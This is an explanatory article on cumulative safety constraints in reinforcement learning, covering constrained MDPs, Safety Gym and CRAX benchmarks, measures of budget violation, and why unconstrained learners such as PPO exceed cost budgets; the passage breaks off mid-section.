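# Cumulative risk constraints in reinforcement learning: safety budgets over episodes and unpredictable cost spikes

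## What does a cumulative safety constraint limit?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Safe reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost for harm or danger and a limit, called the safety budget, on how much cost may accumulate.

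A simulated robot is the example throughout. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated arenas in which robots do simple jobs among things they should avoid. The simplest robot has one motor for turning and one for driving forwards and backwards. In the Goal task, it must reach a marked area on the floor, and then a new goal appears elsewhere. The arena also has hazards scattered around it, which are circles on the ground that the robot can drive straight through.

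At each time step, the agent observes the state (the robot's situation) through motion sensors and a simulated lidar that detects goals and hazards. It then chooses an action, here one number for each motor. The reward is positive when the robot moves towards the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard at that step and 0 otherwise. Hazards don't physically affect the robot, so driving through one loses no reward.

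The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task. In Safety Gym, each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a new random layout. A training run is one complete training of the policy from scratch. For this robot, Ray and colleagues used runs of 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

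### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for this set-up is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write it as a list of eight items, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, c, \rho_0, H, d)$:

- $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of possible states and actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action alone.
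- $r$ and $c$ assign a reward and a non-negative cost to each step.
- $\rho_0$ is the distribution from which the starting state comes. For the robot, it covers the random layouts.
- $H$ is the horizon, the maximum number of steps in an episode.
- $d$ is the budget for the cost of one episode.

A policy $\pi$ running in this environment produces an episode $\tau$ of $T \le H$ steps, with a total reward (the return) and a total cost:

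$$R(\tau) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}, \qquad C(\tau) = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{T-1}.$$

Both totals vary from episode to episode, because layouts differ and because the policy and the environment may both involve chance. The model therefore works with expectations, $J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ and $J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]$, the averages over all the episodes that the policy could produce. The problem is then

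$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected episodic cost is at most $d$. Safety Gym and most of the work that followed it use $d = 25$ and $H = 1{,}000$, so the robot may spend an average of 25 steps per episode, or 2.5% of its time, inside hazards. A designer who cares about several kinds of harm can give each its own cost function and budget.

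The field takes this model from *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), a book that deals more with engineering systems than with robots among hazards. Altman's controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimises one cost while keeping the others under fixed limits. The mathematics is not specific to safety, and the cost could equally be fuel.

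### Why a constraint and not a penalty

More simply, the designer could drop the budget and have the agent maximise $r - wc$, the reward minus the cost weighted by $w$.

The weight $w$ is hard to choose. Suppose that driving around a hazard reduces the robot's reward by 3 and driving through it takes 5 steps. At $w = 0.5$ the penalty for driving through is 2.5, so the best policy does that, but at $w = 0.7$ the penalty is 3.5 and the best policy goes around. The switch happens at $w = 0.6$. That threshold depends on the layout, the robot's speed and the scale of the rewards, which have little to do with how much hazard exposure is acceptable. Ray and colleagues object that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the correct weight before training. A weight that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything.

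OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) makes the same case with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

There is also usually a level of cost below which further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer. A budget marks that level, whereas a penalty reduces the agent's objective for every step that incurs cost, even when few such steps remain.

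Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used *CRAX*, a newer simulated benchmark, to compare an agent that subtracts cost from reward using a fixed weight with one that adjusts the weight during training. On the easiest versions of eight tasks, both agents kept average episodic cost below 25 in seven. On the hardest versions, the fixed-weight agent did so in only two tasks, while the adjustable-weight agent did so in all eight but earned low reward. A fixed penalty can therefore work, but one that is adequate in one environment may fail when the environment becomes more crowded.

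A constraint lets the designer specify an outcome in meaningful units, such as steps inside a hazard, but it does not make a learner obey it. Many constrained algorithms still multiply cost by a weight internally. Tetteh and Fleming point out that, with neural networks, adjusting this weight does not guarantee that even the average cost will end up within budget.

### Three readings of "within budget"

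"The robot stays within a budget of 25" can mean at least three things, and they come apart quickly.

The CMDP limits **expected cost**, $J_C(\pi) \le d$, which is an average over episodes, so a single episode can exceed $d$. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within the limit of 25, although one episode in ten reaches four times that limit.

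A limit on **realised cost** applies to the cost of each individual episode, $C(\tau) \le d$. A robot that has spent 25 steps inside hazards by step 400 must avoid them for the remaining 600. The policy in the example exceeds the limit in ten of every hundred episodes. An almost-sure constraint requires essentially every episode to stay within the limit. Chance constraints limit how often episodes exceed it, and CVaR constraints limit the average cost of the worst episodes. Both lie between a limit on realised cost and a limit on expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. According to Tomilin and colleagues, the limit on expected cumulative cost is the most widely used.

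**Total cost over training.** The hazards that the robot enters while learning are as real as those it enters afterwards, and one may want to limit their sum, $\sum_{k=1}^{K} C(\tau_k)$, over all $K$ episodes of a run. The CMDP sets no such limit. Its budget belongs to an episode, and the count starts again from zero when the next one begins. Over 1,000 episodes, a budget of 25 therefore permits

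$$1{,}000 \times 25 = 25{,}000$$

steps inside hazards. Over the 10,000 episodes of a Safety Gym run it permits 250,000. Someone who hears "a safety budget of 25" and pictures 25 accidents in total is out by a factor of ten thousand. To hold the whole run to a total of 25, the robot would have to average one step inside a hazard every 400 episodes.

A run can also stay within the limit on total cost while exceeding the per-episode limit for a long stretch. Suppose the first 100 episodes cost 80 each and the remaining 900 cost 18 each. The total is 8,000 + 16,200 = 24,200, which is under 25,000, but each of the first 100 episodes cost more than three times its budget. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a good deal if the hazards are people on a factory floor.

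Some constraints apply to the whole of learning. In *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2023) design algorithms that keep average costs below set thresholds over all the steps for which the agent learns. This also limits the total cost, but the permitted total grows with the number of steps.

The expected-cost reading also leaves open which policy must satisfy the constraint, since a training run passes through thousands of policies. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require $J_C(\pi_n) \le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ used in every learning episode $n$, and observe that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only at convergence. Researchers can truthfully say that their method "satisfies the constraint" under either standard. Even the stricter one limits only the average cost of each policy, so a single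 episode may still exceed $d$.

All these readings agree only when the budget is zero. Since costs are never negative, they can average zero only if practically every episode costs zero. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a budget of zero to turn the constraint into a flat prohibition on every costly state and action.

### Discounted and undiscounted cost

So far a step inside a hazard has counted the same whenever it happened. Much of the theory, and most of the algorithms, use a different sum, in which later costs count for less:

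$$J_C^{\gamma}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t c_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives each successive step less weight, partly to keep the total cost finite. In a task that never ends, a robot that keeps entering hazards accumulates infinite undiscounted cost, so comparing two such robots by total cost is meaningless. With discounting, a cost of at most 1 per step adds up to no more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly describes discounted constraints as most useful for infinite horizons, and constraints on whole trajectories as suited to episodes of limited length.

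Discounted and undiscounted costs can differ greatly over a 1,000-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the robot spends its first 25 steps inside a hazard, the undiscounted cost is 25 and the discounted cost is about 22. If it spends its last 25 steps there, the undiscounted cost is still 25, but the discounted cost is about 0.001. If it is inside a hazard at every fourth step throughout the episode, its undiscounted cost is 250, ten times the budget of 25, but its discounted cost is roughly equal to the budget.

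One remedy is to rescale the budget. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) multiply a per-step bound by the infinite sum of the discounts, $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the robot, this gives a budget of $0.025 \times 100 = 2.5$. The conversion is sound when cost accrues at a steady rate, but not when cost is concentrated at the start or end of an episode.

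Many researchers train on discounted cost but evaluate policies on undiscounted cost. Tetteh and Fleming use implementations that train value functions, the networks that predict future reward and cost, on discounted targets, and then evaluate policies by undiscounted totals. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with discounted cost, but call a policy safe when its undiscounted episodic cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. Researchers evaluate on the undiscounted total because it is what people care about and can count. They train on discounted cost because the algorithms mostly descend from work on endless discounted tasks, and some of their techniques do not carry over directly to undiscounted totals. Constrained Policy Optimization, for example, uses old data to estimate how a change of policy will affect discounted cost. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning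 for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) calls that framework "problematic when the cost constraint is undiscounted" and derives a version for average cost per step.

The harm from this mismatch depends on how an algorithm uses discounted predictions. Some algorithms set the weight on cost from the undiscounted totals of recent episodes, so the weight responds to the correct quantity, and they use discounted predictions only to judge which actions are dangerous. The mismatch is more serious in an algorithm that compares a discounted prediction directly with 25.

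Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) argue in *e-COP* that endless discounted tasks and episodic tasks differ in more than arithmetic. An endless discounted task has an optimal policy that doesn't depend on the time step, but in an episode with a fixed end, the best action generally depends on the time left. For example, a shortcut through a hazard may be worth taking at step 300 but pointless at step 995, when the robot can't reach the goal even with the shortcut. They report that methods built for endless tasks can perform poorly or violate their constraints on episodic ones, and they offer an algorithm designed for episodes.

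### What the cost function leaves out

Every quantity above is a sum of $c_t$, so the budget does not limit any harm that $c_t$ leaves out. For example, the first constrained level of Safety Gym's Goal task includes a vase, which represents a fragile object, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost. A robot could knock the vase about for a whole episode and finish with a cost of zero.

The meaning of a budget also depends on how cost is assigned at each step. If the cost is either 0 or 1, a step at the edge of a hazard counts the same as a step in the middle, and 25 separate one-step entries count the same as one stay of 25 steps. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to any unsafe step, however many things the robot was touching. Tetteh and Fleming used navigation tasks from the later Safety-Gymnasium suite, where costs for different kinds of violation are added together,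 so a robot that commits two kinds at once incurs a cost of 2. In CRAX, some costs grow with how deep a foot lands in a hazard zone or how far a walking figure rises above a height limit. All three groups set the budget at 25, which corresponds to 25 unsafe steps for Ray and colleagues, possibly fewer for Tetteh and Fleming, and no fixed number of steps in parts of CRAX.

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that it is hard to write a reward function that expresses what people want, and that a hand-written cost function can fail in the same ways. A constraint may therefore only move the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues replied that techniques for learning rewards from human judgements could also learn costs. They also argued that a cost function should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward function, because a rule against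 striking people applies whatever the robot is building. This second claim is plausible, but they offered it as a conjecture, and their experiments used only hand-written costs.

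## How are violations counted over many episodes?

A Safety Gym run for the simplest robot has 10,000 episodes, each with its own cost. To compare two learners, researchers have to condense those costs into a few numbers, and in 2019 they had no agreed way to do this. According to Ray and colleagues, some compared graphs of average cost by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state during training.

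Whether a learner kept to its safety budget can depend on the measure used. Suppose the budget $d$ is 25 per episode, and four consecutive 1,000-step episodes have total costs of 10, 40, 10 and 40. The average cost per episode is 25, which is within the budget, but two of the four episodes exceed it by 15.

### Cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommended the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the total number of training steps. With $T_k$ for the number of steps in episode $k$,

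$$\text{cost rate} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} C(\tau_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k}.$$

For the robot, this is the share of its whole training time spent inside hazards. Ray and colleagues wanted a measure of safety during training to cover everything the agent does, not only its behaviour in separate test episodes.

In the example, the cost rate is 100 / 4,000 = 0.025. The budget allows 25 / 1,000, also 0.025, so the learner is exactly on budget by this measure even though half of its episodes broke the limit.

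The cost rate is easy to compute and needs no budget, so researchers can use it to rank learners that trained under different limits. It is less reliable when episodes differ in length. For many simulated walking robots, an episode ends when the robot falls over. If a robot falls after 200 steps with a cost of 10, its cost rate is 0.05, twice the rate the budget allows, even though its episodic cost is well under the budget of 25.

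### Signed and positive violation

Theorists usually start from the difference between cost and budget. Signed violation adds up these differences as they are, and positive violation first replaces every negative difference with zero:

$$V_{\text{signed}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(C(\tau_k) - d\big), \qquad V_{+} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; C(\tau_k) - d\big).$$

Over the four episodes, the signed violations total −15 + 15 − 15 + 15 = 0, and the positive violations total 0 + 15 + 0 + 15 = 30.

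The cost rate is signed violation in another form. If every episode lasts $H$ steps, the total cost is $Kd + V_{\text{signed}}$, and dividing by the $KH$ training steps gives

$$\text{cost rate} = \frac{d}{H} + \frac{V_{\text{signed}}}{KH}.$$

The cost rate exceeds the rate the budget allows only when signed violation is above zero. In both measures, low costs in a cautious episode offset high costs in a dangerous one.

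*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this effect "error cancellations" and points out that a limit on the positive sum is stronger than a limit on the signed one. Positive violation is never smaller than signed violation, so limiting the positive sum also limits the signed sum, but limiting the signed sum does not limit the positive one. If the learner in the example kept alternating between 10 and 40 for 10,000 episodes, its signed violation would still be 0, while its positive violation would reach 5,000 × 15 = 75,000.

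*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) makes the same point with a problem that has one state, three actions and episodes of a single step. The agent knows everything about the problem in advance, yet episodes over and under budget can still cancel in the signed sum while the positive violations alone add up to a total that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, note that practical algorithms also alternate between episodes over and under budget, and they cite two experimental papers that observed this.

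Signed violation is the right measure when the harm is a running total. If cost stands for fuel or wear on a part, a low-cost episode makes up for a high-cost one. But an episode without collisions doesn't undo a collision in another, and most of the literature on safe learning is concerned with collisions. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do not consider it safe in practice to compensate for a violation in one episode with extra caution in another.

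Cancellation can also distort the measurement of reward. Theorists measure lost reward by regret, the shortfall against the best policy that satisfies the constraint. A policy that violates the constraint may earn more than this benchmark, in which case its regret for the episode is negative and offsets positive regret in other episodes. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* considers tolerating this, since earning too much reward is not dangerous in itself, but argues for counting only the positive parts of both regret and violation. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that, in its setting, negative regret can offset at most the total positive violation divided by $\delta$, a constant that measures how far below the budget it is possible to stay. Cancellation therefore hides little regret when the learner has little positive violation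 and $\delta$ is not too small.

Both sums remain in use. The same work compares its bound on positive violation with a rival 2026 result for signed violation. Readers comparing two theorems need to check whether each concerns positive or signed violation, because "violation" alone could mean either.

### Expected cost and realised cost

The formulas above use realised cost, $C(\tau_k)$, which is what an observer can record. Most theorems instead use the expected cost of the policy in force during each episode. Yu and colleagues define what they call hard constraint violation as

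$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy that the learner uses in episode $k$. This prevents one policy's caution from offsetting another's excess, but episodes under the same policy can still offset each other.

In the four-episode example, the theoretical sum depends on which policies produced the costs. If the learner switches between a policy that always costs 10 and one that always costs 40, the sum is 30, the same as before. If the costs come from one unchanging policy whose episodes cost 10 or 40 with equal chance, the expected cost is 25, so the theoretical sum stays at 0 however many episodes it runs. Tetteh and Fleming's policy, which costs 100 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest, has no hard violation either, but its realised positive violation over 100 typical episodes is 10 × 75 = 750.

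For a fixed policy, the expected excess is never less than the excess of the expected cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; C(\tau) - d)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

On average, the realised total is at least as large as the theoretical one, so it may be large even when the theoretical total has been proven small.

Theorists have a decent reason to count violations by a policy's expected cost rather than by the cost of each episode. An algorithm controls the policy but not the luck of a particular episode, so a bad layout shouldn't count against it. But expected cost can be hard to estimate during training, because the policy may change after every few episodes and there may never be enough episodes from one policy for an accurate estimate.

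### How often and by how much

Positive violation grows with the length of the run, which makes it awkward for comparing runs of different lengths. Dividing it by the number of episodes gives the mean excess cost. A simpler measure is the violation rate, the share of episodes that exceed the budget. In the example, mean excess cost is 30 / 4 = 7.5 and the violation rate is 0.5. The two are related by

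$$\text{mean excess cost} = \text{violation rate} \times \text{average excess of the violating episodes},$$

here 7.5 = 0.5 × 15. A method can therefore break its budget less often than another and still do worse on mean excess, if its violations are larger.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found this happening in simulation. They studied agents that adapt to a new task without any change to their network weights. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, receives a record of its earlier episodes as input, and its behaviour can improve as the record grows. They compared three methods:

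- Safe AD imitates the recorded histories of a teacher that searches for the hidden task and then performs it within the remaining budget.
- A-Lag is built and trained in the same way, but adds a multiplier that makes actions with high predicted cost less likely. The multiplier rises after an episode over budget and falls after one under budget.
- CDT (Constrained Decision Transformer) is an earlier method, which they trained on the same histories.

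In two of the five tasks, a simulated robot (Ant or HalfCheetah) runs forwards and incurs cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit that it cannot observe. Each test consists of ten 200-step episodes under a budget drawn at random between 0 and 15. Earlier studies of such agents reported only mean episode cost. Kwon and colleagues objected that the mean is not enough when budgets vary, and they are right. If two episodes each incur a cost of 8 under budgets of 2 and 14, mean cost equals mean budget, but the first episode's cost is four times its budget.

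The last column below comes from dividing mean excess cost by the violation rate.

| Task | Method | Mean cost | Violation rate | Mean excess cost | Average excess of violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 5.55 | 0.356 | 2.17 | 6 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 4.08 | 0.184 | 2.23 | 12 |
| Ant | CDT | 43.24 | 0.364 | 40.5 | 111 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 3.70 | 0.123 | 2.46 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 3.59 | 0.158 | 1.99 | 13 |
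| HalfCheetah | CDT | 22.06 | 0.239 | 20.2 | 85 |

In Ant, A-Lag exceeds its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but each violation is about twice as large, so their mean excess is almost the same. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeds its budget more often than Safe AD but by less, and its mean excess is lower. Safe AD and CDT would look equally safe in Ant if only violation rates were reported, because their rates differ by less than one percentage point, but CDT's mean excess is nearly twenty times as high.

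A-Lag also allows a comparison within a single set of trained networks, because its multiplier can be held at zero. In Ant, switching on the multiplier, which is meant to make the agent safer, lowered the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184 but raised mean excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23.

These rankings are uncertain because Kwon and colleagues trained each method with only three random seeds. In both tasks, they tested every trained network over 4,500 episodes, so the averages for each network are fairly precise, but the results vary between seeds. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag's mean cost was 0.34 higher than Safe AD's in one seed and 0.40 and 0.28 lower in the other two. In Ant, the multiplier changed mean cost by −0.06, +0.22 and +1.45, so most of the increase comes from one seed. Kwon and colleagues report return, mean cost and violation rate by seed, but not excess cost, so it is unclear whether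 the near-tie in Ant would hold with more training runs. The case for reporting both measures doesn't depend on that result, because it follows from the arithmetic.

### Violations within an episode

All the measures so far, apart from the theoretical sum, use only an episode's total cost and length. They cannot distinguish a robot that clips the edges of 40 hazards for one step each from a robot that drives into one hazard and stays there for 40 steps.

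Step-wise violation applies a limit to each step instead of each episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give every state a cost between 0 and 1, set a threshold $\theta$, and sum the excess over all steps of all episodes:

$$V_{\text{step}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(0,\; c(s_h^k) - \theta\big),$$

where $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$. They wanted to rule out a second kind of cancellation, between the steps of one episode. Take a ten-step episode with an allowance of 0.1 per step. If one step costs 1 and the other nine cost nothing, the signed differences add up to zero and the episode as a whole is within budget. The step-wise violation is 0.9. If the costly step was a collision with a wall, the nine harmless steps around it are no consolation.

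Step-wise violation suits harms that should never happen. Xiong and colleagues count a policy as acceptable only if it has no chance of entering an unsafe state, which is much stricter than a budget of 25. When costs are only 0 or 1, as with the robot's hazards, the measure is less informative because at $\theta = 0$ it equals total cost. The four episodes score 100, including 20 from the two that stayed within budget. The measure is more useful when costs are graded, because it can then exclude mild exposure and count severe exposure.

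Neither the size of the total nor the threshold on each step captures duration. Expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, does so in three stages:

1. Mark every step of an episode that has a cost above zero.
2. Find the longest unbroken stretch of marked steps and record its length.
3. Average these lengths over the episodes.

The robot that clips 40 edges, with at least one safe step between each, scores 1, while the robot that sits in one hazard for 40 steps scores 40. In the four-episode example, EMCC could be as low as 1, if no two unsafe steps are adjacent, or as high as (10 + 40 + 10 + 40) / 4 = 25, if each episode's unsafe steps form a single block. The other measures would be the same in both cases.

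Duration matters for harms that build up through continuous exposure, such as a motor overheating. A long stretch may also mean that the policy hasn't learned to leave a hazard, whereas brief contacts suggest a policy that takes risky shortcuts and recovers. But because EMCC counts only the longest stay, an episode with a single five-step stay in a hazard scores 5, the same as one with a hundred such stays and a cost of 500. One safe step in the middle of a long stay cuts the score roughly in half. EMCC therefore makes sense as a supplement to a measure of total cost.

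### CRAX and cumulative violation

Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX (Constrained RL Accelerated with JAX) partly because safety experiments were too slow to repeat often. JAX is a programming library that lets both the simulated physics and the learning run on a graphics processor. Their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one graphics processor, and they estimate it would take nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

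The eight tasks involve several kinds of robot:

| Task | What the robot does | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A simple rolling robot reaches a series of goals | Hazards |
| Circle | The same robot orbits a fixed point | Leaving the arena, and hazards at higher levels |
| Push | The same robot pushes a block to a goal | Hazards |
| Velocity | A humanoid moves forwards | Exceeding a speed limit |
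| Height | A humanoid moves forwards | Rising above a height limit |
| Lift | A six-legged robot walks | Putting restricted feet on the ground |
| Pathway | A two-legged walker follows a path | Stepping in hazard zones, or falling |
| Reach | A two-jointed arm reaches for a target | Touching hazards |

Each task has three levels of difficulty. In Goal, the lowest level has 12 hazards that the robot can pass through, and the highest adds eight solid ones. In Lift, the robot must keep two of its six feet off the ground at the lowest level and four at the highest. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods, and one that ignores cost, for 500 million steps each, which is fifty times the length of a Safety Gym run for the simplest robot. They normally used a budget of 25 and ten random seeds.

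They observed that two methods can finish with the same reward and cost after very different amounts of violation on the way. To measure the difference, they defined cumulative violation, or CumViol. If $\hat{C}(t)$ is the episodic cost of the policy as evaluated after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$, then

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(t_1 - t_0)} \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \max\big(0,\; \hat{C}(t) - d\big)\, dt.$$

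CumViol is the average excess during training as a fraction of the budget. A value of 0 means that the cost was never above the budget in any evaluation, and a value of 1 means that the average excess equals the budget. With a budget of 25, costs of 10, 40, 10 and 40 from four equally spaced evaluations give an average excess of 7.5, so CumViol is 7.5 / 25 = 0.3. Dividing by the budget makes the figure comparable between tasks with different budgets.

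CumViol shows better than the cost rate whether a learner respected its budget, because it does not let cautious periods offset dangerous ones. However, Ray and colleagues had advised using every training episode, whereas CumViol uses only evaluations and so misses any spike between them. The result also depends on how many episodes go into each evaluation. If one evaluation averaged all four episodes of the example, the cost would be exactly 25, and CumViol would be 0 instead of 0.3. The same gap between expected and realised cost appears whenever someone averages costs before subtracting the budget.

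CumViol also doesn't show when violations happen. A learner that exceeds its budget by 30% throughout training has a CumViol of 0.3, and so does one that exceeds it by 300% for the first tenth of training and then never again. Only the second has learned to comply, though its early training was much more dangerous.

### What to log

Nearly all of these measures can hide a single extreme episode. Suppose a robot has 9,999 episodes with a cost of 20 and one in which it spends all 1,000 steps inside a hazard. Its cost rate is 0.0201, well below the permitted 0.025, and its signed violation is about −49,000. The violation rate is 0.0001 and the mean excess cost is below 0.1. Positive violation is 975, but 975 episodes that were each over budget by 1 would give the same total. Only the highest episodic cost, 1,000, clearly shows the extreme episode.

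| Measure | Value in the four-episode example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.025 | Excess that cautious episodes offset; differences in episode length |
| Signed violation | 0 | Excess that cautious episodes offset |
| Positive violation | 30 | Whether the excess came from one episode or many |
| Violation rate | 0.5 | The size of each violation |
| Mean excess cost | 7.5 | How often violations happen; rare spikes in a long run |
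| Step-wise violation, $\theta = 0$ | 100 | Whether the episode was within its budget |
| EMCC | 1 to 25 | The number of separate violations and the severity of each step |
| CumViol | 0.3 | Violations between evaluations; when in training they happened |

Every summary leaves some of these gaps, but a monitor that keeps a short record of each episode can compute any summary later. For each training episode, the record should contain the undiscounted total cost, the number of steps, the reason the episode ended and the budget in force. It should also contain the highest cost of any single step, the number of separate unsafe stretches and the length of the longest. If a task has several kinds of cost, each needs its own total, because in a combined total less speeding could offset more collisions. Computing step-wise violation with a threshold above zero requires the cost of every step, at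 least for the episodes that went over budget and preferably for all.

Evaluation episodes belong in the same log under a separate label, so that nobody takes a set of tests without violations as evidence that training had none. Each entry also needs the random seed, the number of training steps so far and an identifier for the policy version. With that identifier, an analyst can group the episodes from one policy and estimate its expected cost, which is the quantity the theorems are about.

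## Why do learners without a constraint exceed a safety budget?

An unconstrained learner maximises only expected return. The environment may report a cost at every step, and researchers may record it, but the learning algorithm never uses it. The usual examples are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), two general-purpose algorithms that researchers often apply to robot control.

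Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO on all eight CRAX tasks. Its final policies had an average cost per episode below the budget of 25 on two tasks at level 1 (25%), one at level 2 (12%) and none at level 3. These are percentages of tasks, not episodes.

| Task | PPO's average cost, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 100.4 | 97.3 | 192.7 |
| Circle | 45.0 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Push | 227.7 | 368.1 | 461.3 |
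| Velocity | 1,153.0 | 1,244.7 | 606.5 |
| Height | 20.2 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Lift | 59.5 | 59.1 | 135.9 |
| Pathway | 15.0 | 21.8 | 36.7 |
| Reach | 84.8 | 74.1 | 105.6 |

SAC exceeded the budget on all four level 1 tasks it was trained on: Goal, Reach, Height and a version of Velocity with a four-legged robot.

### An objective without cost

In CRAX's Goal task, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = a(\ell_{t-1} - \ell_t) + b\,n_t,$$

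where $\ell_t$ is the distance to the goal, $n_t$ is the number of goals reached at that step, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed weights. Hazards don't appear in the formula. The robot earns the same total for closing the distance whichever route it takes, but a detour leaves less time for further goals. The best route is therefore usually a straight line, even when the line crosses a hazard.

Tomilin and colleagues illustrate this with one level 1 episode from each of two learners. PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, a constrained method that switches to reducing cost whenever its estimated cost is over the limit, drove around most of them and reached 31. Driving through hazards gave PPO an average reward about 10% higher than CRPO's (36.6 versus 33.2), at about four times the average cost (100.4 versus 24.8).

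In other tasks, staying safe means giving up more reward. The reward in Circle is highest at a set distance from the centre, which at level 3 is outside the permitted arena. The PPO agent circled at that distance for the whole of the illustrated episode. PPO earned an average reward of 127.5, while CRPO, which mostly kept to a tighter loop inside the boundary, earned 67.4. Reward and safety also conflict by design in Velocity, where moving forwards faster earns more reward but exceeding the speed limit incurs cost.

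But an unconstrained learner can also incur cost without gaining any reward from it. On level 1 of Push, PPO earned a reward of 64.5 at a cost of 227.7, while FOCOPS, a constrained method that limits how far each update can change the policy, earned 64.3 at a cost of 24.4. PPO's objective ignores cost, so it gives no advantage to the lower-cost policy when rewards are nearly equal. On level 2 of Goal, FOCOPS earned more than twice as much reward as PPO (73.3 against 30.0) at a quarter of the cost. A plausible explanation is that hitting the solid obstacles added on this level slows a robot down as well as incurring cost, so a learner penalised for touching them also learns to move more efficiently.

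In the earlier Safety Gym results, safety appeared to require giving up more return. In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared learners across 18 environments. TRPO, an older unconstrained relative of PPO, had 9% more return and 13% more excess cost than PPO. A version of PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost had 97% less excess cost than standard PPO but only 24% of its return. It earned 35% of PPO's return in the environments with fewer hazards and 13% in the denser ones. The CRAX results suggest that some of this loss came from the methods rather than the tasks, although the two suites differ and CRAX agents train for much longer.

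Unsafe behavior can also persist after a constraint is added. On the hardest version of Reach, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO without a constraint for half the available steps, then started constrained learners from its network. After training for the remaining steps, every constrained method except FOCOPS was still over budget. The same procedure worked well in Pathway, so an unsafe starting policy isn't always hard to correct.

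### Exploration

A new agent has no data on which actions earn reward or what they cost, so it has to try many of them. This affects constrained learners too. In the level 1 Push and Circle tasks, all four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked through training went noticeably over budget, because an agent must learn which actions are unsafe before it can avoid them.

According to Ray and colleagues, standard learners that have neither a model of the environment nor a store of past experience are fundamentally limited because they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. PPO is one such learner. It collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates the policy, and discards the batch.

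An unconstrained learner learns nothing about safety from unsafe events, whereas a constrained learner can learn from its early violations. If the robot reaches its goal sooner by driving through a hazard, PPO makes that manoeuvre more likely next time.

### How PPO and SAC generate random actions

Neither algorithm has a separate phase in which exploration ends. Both learn a stochastic policy, and they explore by drawing actions from it. *On the model-based stochastic value gradient for continuous reinforcement learning* (2020) gives the formula for SAC, and CRAX uses the same type of distribution for PPO:

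$$u = \tanh(\mu(s) + \sigma(s)\,\epsilon).$$

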